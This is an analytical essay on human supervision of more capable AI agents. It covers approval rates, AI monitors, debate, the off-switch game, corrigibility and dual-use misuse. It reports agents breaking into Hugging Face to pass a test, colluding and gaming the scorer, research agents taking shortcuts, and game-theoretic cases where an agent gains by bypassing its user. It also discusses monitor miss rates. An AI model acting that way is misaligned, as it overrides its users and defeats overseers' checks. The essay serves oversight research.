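Coding agents are the largest natural experiment on supervision so far. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before taking potentially risky actions, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests.

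Most of the requests are probably fine, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, but it does create the conditions that Bainbridge described. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If bad requests are as rare as we hope, users will get used to approving requests.

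*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and may well be better supervision, since a user who has learned which tasks go badly can focus on those. However, the data do not show whether she interrupts at the right moments, and she can't interrupt a break-in that happens while she is away.

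There is also too much to read. Spending 30 seconds on each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later counted in July's intrusion would have taken one person about 147 hours, or more than six days without sleep, and 30 seconds is very little time to understand a line of code written by an expert hacker. The agents took four to five days. At 30 seconds per action, half a dozen people working in shifts, two at a time, could just about have kept up, but nobody knew beforehand which 17,600 actions to read. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and the 70,000 messages and files that some of them exchanged would have taken another 583 hours to read at the same speed.

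This is much of the case for having AI systems watch other AI systems, a practice Chris Painter of METR discussed in US Senate testimony in September 2026. Claude Code now has an "auto mode" in which a second model examines the agent's actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. In Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

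At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 17,600 harmless actions would produce about 70 alerts, which a person could read in 35 minutes. Missed dangerous actions are a bigger worry. A monitor that misclassifies one dangerous step is likely to misclassify the next for the same reason, so three in a row would probably all get past it more often than the roughly once in 200 attempts expected if its mistakes were independent. Somebody still has to test the monitor, but that is easier than reading every action, because testers can plant bad actions in advance and count how many it catches.

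### Work that is easier to check than to do

Supervision is easiest when checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the result in an afternoon, without trusting Cole or knowing how he did it.

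Checking mathematical proofs by computer is about as good as supervision of a more capable tool can get. In a language such as Lean, the author writes a proof as a series of formal steps, and a small program checks that each one follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on the author's ability or honesty, or on whether the author is a person or an AI. The user has to trust the checker, which is short enough for experts to examine closely, instead of the model that wrote the proof.

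However, the checker does not test whether the user asked the right question. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's questions. The proof was valid, but mathematicians soon noticed that the statement Aristotle had worked from was easier than a version in an earlier paper, and that the harder version remained open. A person still had to compare the formal statement with what mathematicians wanted to know, which takes understanding, but much less than finding the proof would have.

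Most work is further from this ideal. Software can pass every test and still contain a security flaw that nobody thought to test for. The office manager can easily see whether her agent has sorted out the invoices, but not what else it did with her password. The only conclusive way to check a business strategy or a drug's effects over twenty years may be to wait. Users therefore tend to get good evidence about whether the agent finished the job, but much worse evidence about its side effects, which usually include any harm that nobody ordered.

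### Weak teachers and strong students

When nobody can check a model's work directly, training it to need less checking might help. But training usually relies on people to say which answers are good, so a model that outperforms them could learn their mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no model that was better than people at everything, so they used a small model in place of the human teacher. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and they trained a much stronger model on these labels.

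They measured how much of the gap in ability the strong model recovered. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 84% after training on the teacher's flawed labels, it has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gap. Recovering 0% of the gap would mean the strong model is no better than its teacher.

The students usually did better than their teachers. With a method that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, although its teacher was only about as good as GPT-2. Presumably GPT-4 could already do these tasks, and the labels mainly served to specify the task. But when the researchers trained models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how companies train their products, the students recovered only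 about a tenth of the gap.

Anthropic has since asked AI agents to find better methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days on a small version of the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five more days. Their best method also worked well on new mathematics problems, but it recovered only 47% of the gap on coding and brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training a full-sized model. Some of the agents also looked for shortcuts, such as running code to find the right answers instead of learning from the weak teacher. The human researchers caught this, but it shows that when AI agents do research on supervision, people have to supervise that research too.

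In all of these experiments, the researchers could calculate the recovered share only because they already had the correct answers. On a task that no person can do or check, nobody would know whether the student had recovered 97% of the gap or had only learned to sound convincing.

### Letting two models argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which one wins. For example, one model might claim that a million-line program is safe to install, while its opponent claims that line 4,012 sends the customer's passwords to a stranger. Instead of reading the whole program, the judge can look at that line, or listen to the models argue about it until the disagreement is small enough for her to settle.

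Irving and his colleagues compare debate with the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can solve the class of problems known as NP if she is given short proofs to check. If two perfect debaters argue in front of her, she can in principle solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is believed to be much larger. She only has to follow one line of the argument, because each debater has an incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest claim.

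Real debaters and judges are imperfect, so researchers have tested the idea. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about short stories. The judges could not read the stories, but they could see quotations that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the true side more than the false one when an opponent was present.

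These judges were at a disadvantage only because they had not read the story, and they could have answered the questions easily after an hour with it. The user of a model that solves FrontierMath problems has a different disadvantage, because they lack the ability to follow the work. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the judge had not seen a text that the debaters had. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, as in mathematics questions, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

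Debate also has a theoretical weakness. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the bad step, and the judge has no reason to believe her. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate that avoids this problem in theory, under assumptions about how the argument divides into parts. It is not yet clear how often real arguments satisfy these assumptions.

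### When the reviewer is open to persuasion

In ordinary use, an agent asks a person who may be tired for permission and gives its reasons, and nobody argues the other side. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that when an AI explained its recommendations, people became more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. The systems in that study were not especially eloquent, and today's models argue far better.

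*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is hardly reassuring for human supervision, because people are more reluctant to part with their own money than to click "approve". However, persuading somebody to give to charity is different from persuading an engineer to approve a change to a server, and the engineer may have tests to run and rules to follow.

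An agent could mislead a reviewer without intending to. Hackenburg and colleagues found in a study of political persuasion, with about 77,000 participants, that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model that has learned to give explanations people like could persuade a reviewer to make a bad decision because its account of a mistake sounds better than the truth.

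A company can reduce the risk by having reviewers look at what the agent did before they read its explanation, or by having a second model argue against approval. It can also require evidence that does not depend on how well the agent argues, such as a test result or a machine-checked proof. When no such evidence exists and the reviewer could not do the work herself, her approval is mostly evidence that the agent made a good case. It then makes more sense to limit which accounts, files and money the agent can touch before it starts, much as the Geneva draft limits a weapon's targets, area and time.

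## Whether the less capable party can stay in control in principle

People argued about whether a less capable party can control a more capable machine long before AI agents existed. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published a warning about learning machines in the journal *Science*. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied in the same journal that September.

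### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His main counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener granted that we may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does. But if we understand it only after the machine has finished, we cannot prevent any harm, just as a driver who notices a wall after hitting it cannot avoid the crash.

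He also saw that the power to stop a machine is useless without the information to know when to stop it. He compared us to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. OpenAI was in much the same situation during the attack on Hugging Face.

A machine that we cannot stop in time will carry out whatever purpose we gave it, including the parts we stated badly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. He also imagined a military machine that learns from war games and wins by their scoring rules at the cost of national survival. He concluded that if we can't interfere once such a machine has started, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

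Samuel had written the best-known checkers program. In the passages of his reply quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

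Learning systems have clearly made Samuel's claim about rules out of date. He chose which features of a checkers position his program could consider, and let it adjust how much each one counted. The engineers who train a modern language model choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes the rules by which it plans a break-in. Samuel's claim that a machine's goals derive from its makers' goals has held up better. OpenAI had told its agents to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face to do so. But a machine can derive a goal from ours that we would never have approved. Even if nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, this is not very reassuring, because a chess program can beat its programmers even though its every move follows from its code and the position on the board.

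Wiener's argument is also dated, because he was mostly worried about speed. An engineer can solve that problem, with some drawbacks, by making the machine wait. But waiting doesn't help a user who couldn't check the machine's work even with unlimited time.

In comments drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears were "largely unjustified", and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He had a point about blame, because if a machine pursues a badly stated purpose, the fault lies with the people who stated it or switched it on. But Wiener did not blame the machine either, and people who are entirely to blame for what a machine does may still be unable to stop it.

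### What the halting problem rules out

Wiener thought control would be difficult. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) goes further and argues that it is mathematically impossible to control a machine far more intelligent than any human. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021.

The argument rests on the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. Suppose a perfect harm checker could examine any program and determine whether running it would hurt people. We could then write a program that runs a second program and, if the second one finishes, cuts the power to a hospital. Our program would be harmful exactly when the second one finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore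 solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

For example, the first part of the trick program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. A checker that is never wrong would have to establish whether such a number exists before it could determine whether the hospital is safe.

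The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that people cannot contain powerful AI, concedes that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs". A checker could still be right about every program anybody wants to run. It could also block any program it cannot prove harmless, which would stop some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if its controls also let it act whenever there is no reason to predict harm.

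People have proved important properties of particular programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. That core is roughly 8,700 lines of C, a language in which anyone could also write the trick program.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention that such proofs are used in train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligent machine would take the state of the whole world as its input, and that restricting it enough to check it would make it useless against epidemics or poverty. This worry is reasonable, but they have not proved it. We might let a machine analyze an epidemic without restriction while limiting what it can do, for instance by allowing it to propose a vaccine that people then test in the usual way.

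We can learn rather little from the general theorem about which particular systems we can check, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that runs the longest before halting among programs of its size. No method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, and the paper noted that about 40 programs might run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled every remaining case and proved that the record stands. Programs with six states already seem much harder, since at least one of them halts only if a notoriously difficult kind of number sequence behaves in a certain way.

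Today's AI models are hard to check for more ordinary reasons than the halting problem. Nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough for a proof, and solving the halting problem would not provide that definition. A large model's behaviour also depends on billions of parameters or more.

### The off-switch game

Even if people can't predict what a machine will do, they might be safe if it lets them stop it. But a robot can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off, so nearly any goal gives a capable machine some reason to keep people away from the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies when a machine would have reason to leave the switch alone.

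"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that can take an action at once, ask a person first, or switch itself off. If it asks, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot is designed to do what is good for her, but it may be unsure whether the action is good. If she always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If the robot is already certain, it gains nothing by asking, and it loses something if she might make a mistake.

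Suppose an agent wants to reorganise a company's accounts. The action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A perfect user would allow the good action and block the bad one, so asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A user who errs at rate *e* blocks that share of the good actions and allows that share of the bad ones. Asking her is worth

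0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

Going ahead without asking is worth 7, so asking the user is better only if her error rate, *e*, is below 2/11, or about 0.18. The agent should therefore ask a user who is wrong one time in ten, because asking is then worth 7.9, but not one who is wrong three times in ten, because asking is then worth only 5.7.

The limit becomes stricter as the agent gets better at choosing actions. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, it changes as follows.

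| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect user | Asking pays if the user errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% of the time |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

A user who was worth consulting about last year's agent may therefore not be worth consulting about this year's, even though she is as good at her job as before.

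Higher stakes make the user more useful. If the bad action has a 1% chance but causes a loss of 500 instead of 20, asking her is better than acting at once as long as she errs less than about a third of the time. The kind of mistake also matters. In the original example, asking a user who approves everything is worth exactly as much as acting at once, but a user who blocks more than 22% of the good actions isn't worth asking even if she catches every bad one. So a person who understands little of the agent's work can still be a useful supervisor if she intervenes only when something looks terribly wrong.

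Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool obviously should not let the child switch it off. The robot in the game has no goal except the person's good, so when it has reason to bypass her, she is better off if it does. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more generally that whether a machine lets people correct it is logically independent of whether it brings them a net benefit. The case for keeping less competent users in control therefore needs another reason, and the best one is that the machine may be wrong about itself.

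Suppose the agent's action has a 10% chance of being bad, but the agent puts the chance at 1%. By its own calculation, it should ignore a user who errs 10% of the time. At the true 10% risk, asking her is worth 7.9 and acting without asking is worth 7, so the agent's overconfidence makes her worse off. An agent that judges both its own reliability and its user's is most likely to bypass her when it is overconfident. This is a strong argument for a switch that works whether or not the agent agrees, such as one that cuts off its access from outside.

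The model also makes several large assumptions. The robot must already be trying to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. The model also assumes that asking her has no drawbacks, that there is only one decision, and that the robot can learn about her wishes only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn her wishes from that source, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results beyond the original paper's particular bell-curve beliefs and pattern of human error, so those assumptions matter less.

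The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, which is false for a user whose agent outperforms her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of the user's operating system, either the old or the new. The user knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one.

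If the assistant always asks and all four combinations are equally likely, the user does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So a helpful assistant sometimes has reason to bypass a perfectly rational user.

In this example, the assistant could tell her which code it has. She would then decide every case correctly, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, it never needs to bypass her. But an agent that has taken thousands of steps can't explain them all in a message she has time to read. The same paper shows that when communication is limited, the best plan can have the machine ask less often than it would with no communication.

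Today's agents do not calculate their choices in this way, and developers mostly try to train them to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the hope that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown will make deference a stable habit. This could work even for a user who errs 30% of the time, because the agent would not be weighing her judgment against its own. However, the habit may not last in situations that the training did not cover.

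### Boards, patients and voters

Wiener compared capable machines to the educated Greek slaves of ancient Rome, some of whom must have dominated their less intelligent masters. He wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. Chess programs are a counterexample, because they beat every human player and people can easily shut them down. His comparison is more convincing for machines that understand the people giving them orders.

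Less expert people often direct more expert ones fairly well. Directors of a company know less about its business than the chief executive, patients know less than their surgeons, and voters know less than ministers. Economists study these relationships as principal-agent problems, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to a company and its employee. They note that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, need not start with interests of its own, but that no contract or stated goal can cover every situation in advance.

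The less expert party often knows something the expert doesn't. In 1981 Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine that they had cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered a better chance of survival but would remove their normal voice, while radiation would probably preserve it. About a fifth of them preferred radiation. A surgeon can know far more about cancer than her patient without knowing how many years of life he would give up to keep his voice. Even a very capable AI agent therefore has a reason to ask its user about goals, though not necessarily about the technical steps.

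People who know what they want still need a way to get the expert to do it. Companies give executives shares and can fire them, surgeons value their reputations, and ministers want to win the next election. These incentives work because the experts want money, respect and office, and because results eventually become visible. A model has no salary, reputation or office to lose. Developers can reward it during training, but they reward whatever scores well, which may differ from what they wanted, and the agents in July spent much of their effort on the scorer. Threatening to retire a model would influence it only if it cared about continuing to exist, and caring about that would make it more dangerous. Incentives still apply to the companies that build and deploy agents, which can lose customers and money.

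A layperson does not have to judge an expert alone if the expert's rivals can help. A patient can ask a second surgeon, a board can hire outside auditors, and opposition parties and journalists look for a minister's mistakes. Users can similarly ask one AI model to check another, which is part of the idea behind debate. But two copies of one model are not independent, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the second model may miss the first one's mistakes. Agents may also work together when they are supposed to work separately, as OpenAI's did in July.

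Law gives the weaker party some protection when their judgment fails. Directors and executives owe duties to their companies, patients can sue careless surgeons, and constitutions require governments to leave office after they lose elections. An AI agent can't fear prison, so the law has to act on the people behind it. That may be enough when an identifiable person runs the agent and can still stop it.

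These arrangements can fail badly among humans too. In 1999 the board of the energy company Enron set aside its own code of conduct so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The directors could have refused or fired him, but they relied on information from the people they were supposed to supervise. The partnerships helped hide losses, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Fastow needed accountants, lawyers and bankers to help him, and one Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman in writing a few months before the collapse. Anyone who needs many human helpers to commit fraud runs the risk that someone will object, and an AI agent that does most of the work with copies of itself runs less of that risk.

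Developers have some powers over software that no board has over an executive. They can test a model before releasing it, keep a complete record of its actions, and run it again from the same starting point to see what it does. Customers mostly lack these powers, so someone who hires an agent for an afternoon is more like a patient who has never met the surgeon and cannot look up her record.

### Normal technology or control inversion

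Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are influential defenders of the view that people can stay in charge. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should control, without needing drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They argue that control depends on how much power a system has, and that an intelligent system does not automatically become powerful. Factory workers have long controlled machines much stronger than themselves using guards, limits and emergency stops. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar protections for AI, such as monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs. They expect human work to shift towards specifying and overseeing what AI does, as factory work shifted from lifting things to running machines.

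They also doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, a prediction that others can test. AI's success against professional canvassers is some evidence against it, although giving to charity is not obviously against a donor's interests. If AI turns out to be far more persuasive than people, the comparison with a factory gets weaker, because factory machines can't persuade workers to remove safety guards.

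Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues the opposite in *Control Inversion* (2025). By control he means being able to understand a system, change its goals, limit what it does, override its decisions, and shut it down. He thinks people could not keep these powers over superintelligent agents, which would end up absorbing power instead of giving it to whoever built them. He compares people overseeing such agents to a chief executive whose staff work fifty times faster than he does and get through about ten working weeks during each of his days. The executive could either sign whatever they gave him or delay the work, and the company would fall behind its competitors if he delayed it.

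In Aguirre's story, the chief executive delegates one decision after another, each for a good reason, until he can't take them back. He can lose control this way even if nobody rebels. This is his most plausible argument because it doesn't assume anything about the machines' goals. But Aguirre is writing about superintelligence, so the argument doesn't show that people have already lost control of agents that can do a week's work.

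Both sides can cite the intrusion at Hugging Face. Ordinary monitoring would probably have caught it much earlier, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI did not use the monitoring it had, which is closer to what Aguirre would predict from companies in a race. For current systems, the normal technology argument seems better supported as a claim about what people can do than as a forecast of what companies will do.

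### Keeping AI a tool

Several researchers and executives accept that very capable autonomous agents may be impossible to control, and propose not building them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre recommends building powerful tools instead of systems that combine great intelligence, broad ability and autonomy.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a related argument in a September 2026 essay. He describes current AI systems as "sequence completion engines, internally hollow" that follow instructions and pursue goals set by people, and he insists that they must stay that way (Metz, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike*). He mainly criticises Anthropic, saying that the document it uses to shape Claude's behaviour encourages the model to think of itself as an entity with preferences of its own. TRT Haber's *Microsoft*, a Turkish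 report on the essay, says that he cites the Hugging Face attack and asks how much more dangerous the agents would have been if they had believed that their rights were under threat.

That seems a fair reason not to train models to believe such things. But no one has shown that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought of themselves as people. They were trying to pass a test, which is more or less what Suleyman wants a hollow engine to do. A system without a sense of self can still pursue a goal we gave it by means we would have forbidden, so Suleyman's description of AI does not solve Wiener's problem.

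Other parts of his programme address that problem more directly. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* reports his argument that developers must be able to set enforceable limits on a system before they worry about giving it good values, because alignment without such limits amounts to "asking nicely". He also favours systems that are superhuman in only one field and, in a commentary reprinted by interest.co.nz, says that they must remain subordinate to humanity forever. A Microsoft medical system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20%. Such a system can recommend a test, but a doctor has to order it. The doctor may be unable to tell when the advice is wrong, but a system confined to diagnosis can't act outside that field, for example by moving the hospital's money.

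Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and sells AI agents, so its customers will see how much capability it is willing to give up for human control.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would remove the goals as well. In the "Scientist AI" they proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), one part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not choose actions or try to bring anything about. A researcher could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, and the answer would not depend on what she hoped to hear.

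Bengio also proposes using Scientist AI as a guard for agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block it if the probability is too high. This avoids the impossibility proof, because the guard may err on the side of caution and does not have to be right about every program. But somebody still has to define serious harm, and the guard has to predict well enough to notice what a very capable agent is trying to do. It is an open question whether anyone can build a system that predicts that well without acquiring goals. A system that answers questions can also influence people through its answers, so its designers have to make sure that training never rewards it for the effects of those answers.

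Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, gave the main objection to all such proposals in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argues that a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read it and act, so its user will lose to a competitor whose agent acts at once. A trader who approves each trade by hand, for example, cannot compete for long with a program that trades by itself. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to think about. Even a system that only answers questions can easily be turned into an agent, since a user can ask it which action would best achieve her goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat.

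The economic part has mostly proved correct. Experienced users of Claude Code often let it approve all of its own actions, apparently because they find that more convenient. They have some excuse, since in the off-switch game a user who often blocks good actions makes the results worse. But the risk sometimes falls on someone other than the user, as when the café owner's agent saves her an hour and the wholesaler is harmed by the break-in.

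Because users prefer agents, tools will not prevail everywhere without regulation, but that preference does not force governments to allow agents everywhere. Regulators still require at least two pilots on large passenger flights, although airlines could save money by dropping one. Aviation authorities can enforce that rule because airliners are few, expensive and easy to find. It would be much harder to stop someone from connecting a question answerer to a short program on a laptop.

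## Dual use and the limits of punishing users

Most people who connect an AI model to a program on their laptop want help with their work, but somebody who wants to rob or kill people can use the same model. This makes AI a *dual-use technology*, meaning that its beneficial and harmful uses rest on the same materials, knowledge or skill. People who hold users responsible would let everyone have such a tool and punish whoever misuses it. Most countries treat kitchen knives roughly this way. It works tolerably well because one person with a knife can do limited harm, and the police have a good chance of catching him.

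### Three definitions of dual use

The oldest definition of dual use contrasts civil with military use. Governments use it to decide which exports need a licence. For example, a machine tool may need one if it can make parts for missiles as well as cars. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how concern about dual use later moved from technologies to scientific research, and cites an influential American report from 2004 as an example.

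Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, point out that the distinction between good and harmful purposes differs from the one between civilian and military purposes. A drug company that secretly spread a disease to sell the cure would have a civilian purpose, but a harmful one. An army that studies how an enemy might spread the disease, so that it can protect people, may have a good purpose. Miller and Selgelid also distinguish the original users of research from secondary users, who use the results for something else.

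Almost anything is dual-use on this definition, since people can misuse even a bath towel. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) narrows the definition by requiring that the risk of bad use be high enough to make it unclear whether the researcher may go ahead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a third approach. The treaty, overseen by the OPCW, counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against poisons, and riot control by police. Whether a chemical is a weapon therefore depends partly on what its owner intends to do with it. The rule about quantities helps because a factory owner can lie about his purpose but will struggle to explain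 having a hundred times as much of a chemical as his products need.

Fertiliser suits this approach best. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The line between civil and military use doesn't separate him from an ordinary farmer, because neither was working for an army. Fertiliser is both beneficial and harmful, but knowing that doesn't tell a shop whom to serve. The treaty covers poisons and not explosives, but a shop could borrow its test and ask whether the order fits the customer's fields. The European Union does something similar by restricting sales to the general public while letting farmers buy. The test is not foolproof, since McVeigh's accomplice bought fertiliser from a farm cooperative under a false name, in amounts that would have looked normal for a farm.

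A vaccine laboratory is harder to classify. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule about purposes and quantities, but quantity is weaker evidence of purpose when the material can multiply, and Miller and Selgelid note that the treaty has no organisation to check compliance. They also describe Australian scientists who wanted to control plagues of mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Their purpose was innocent, so they would not have broken a rule about purposes. The worry was that a secondary user might read their 2001 article and try something similar with smallpox.

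Someone using software that finds security flaws may not decide what to do with a flaw until the software has found it. An attacker and a defender run the same search and get the same answer, and differ in whether they then exploit the flaw or report it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a request for the best way to hack a particular network, which could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. There is also no suspicious quantity to look for, because an attacker may need only one flaw in a popular program.

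Courts seem right to consider a user's purpose when deciding whether he deserves punishment. But a supplier can't see that purpose, and has less indirect evidence of it for software than for fertiliser. A rule about purposes also doesn't cover harm that nobody ordered. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and no treaty would prohibit that purpose.

### When the tool supplies the skill

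The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with science degrees. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. The cult also used a nerve agent, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Japan eventually executed its leaders, but the threat of punishment had not stopped them from attempting the biological attacks, which failed at least partly because the cult lacked skill in biology.

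The training needed to work with dangerous pathogens also screens people. It usually takes years, spent among teachers and colleagues who may notice if something is wrong with a trainee, and it gives him a career that he could lose. Someone who gets the skill from a tool can skip those years. He is no less to blame for an attack, but a society that relies on punishing people like him has lost the protection that their incompetence used to provide.

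Suppose 10 million people use such a tool and ten of them intend mass harm. If each of the ten has a 0.1% chance of success per year without the tool, we should expect one successful attack a century. If the tool raises that chance to 2%, we should expect one every five years, even though nobody's intentions have become worse and the other users have done nothing wrong. To bring the rate back down by deterrence alone, the law would have to dissuade 95% of the ten, who are probably among the hardest people to dissuade.

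These numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on how much the tool improves an attacker's chances. Researchers have begun to measure that improvement in biology.

### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, working alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI and half to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

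The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

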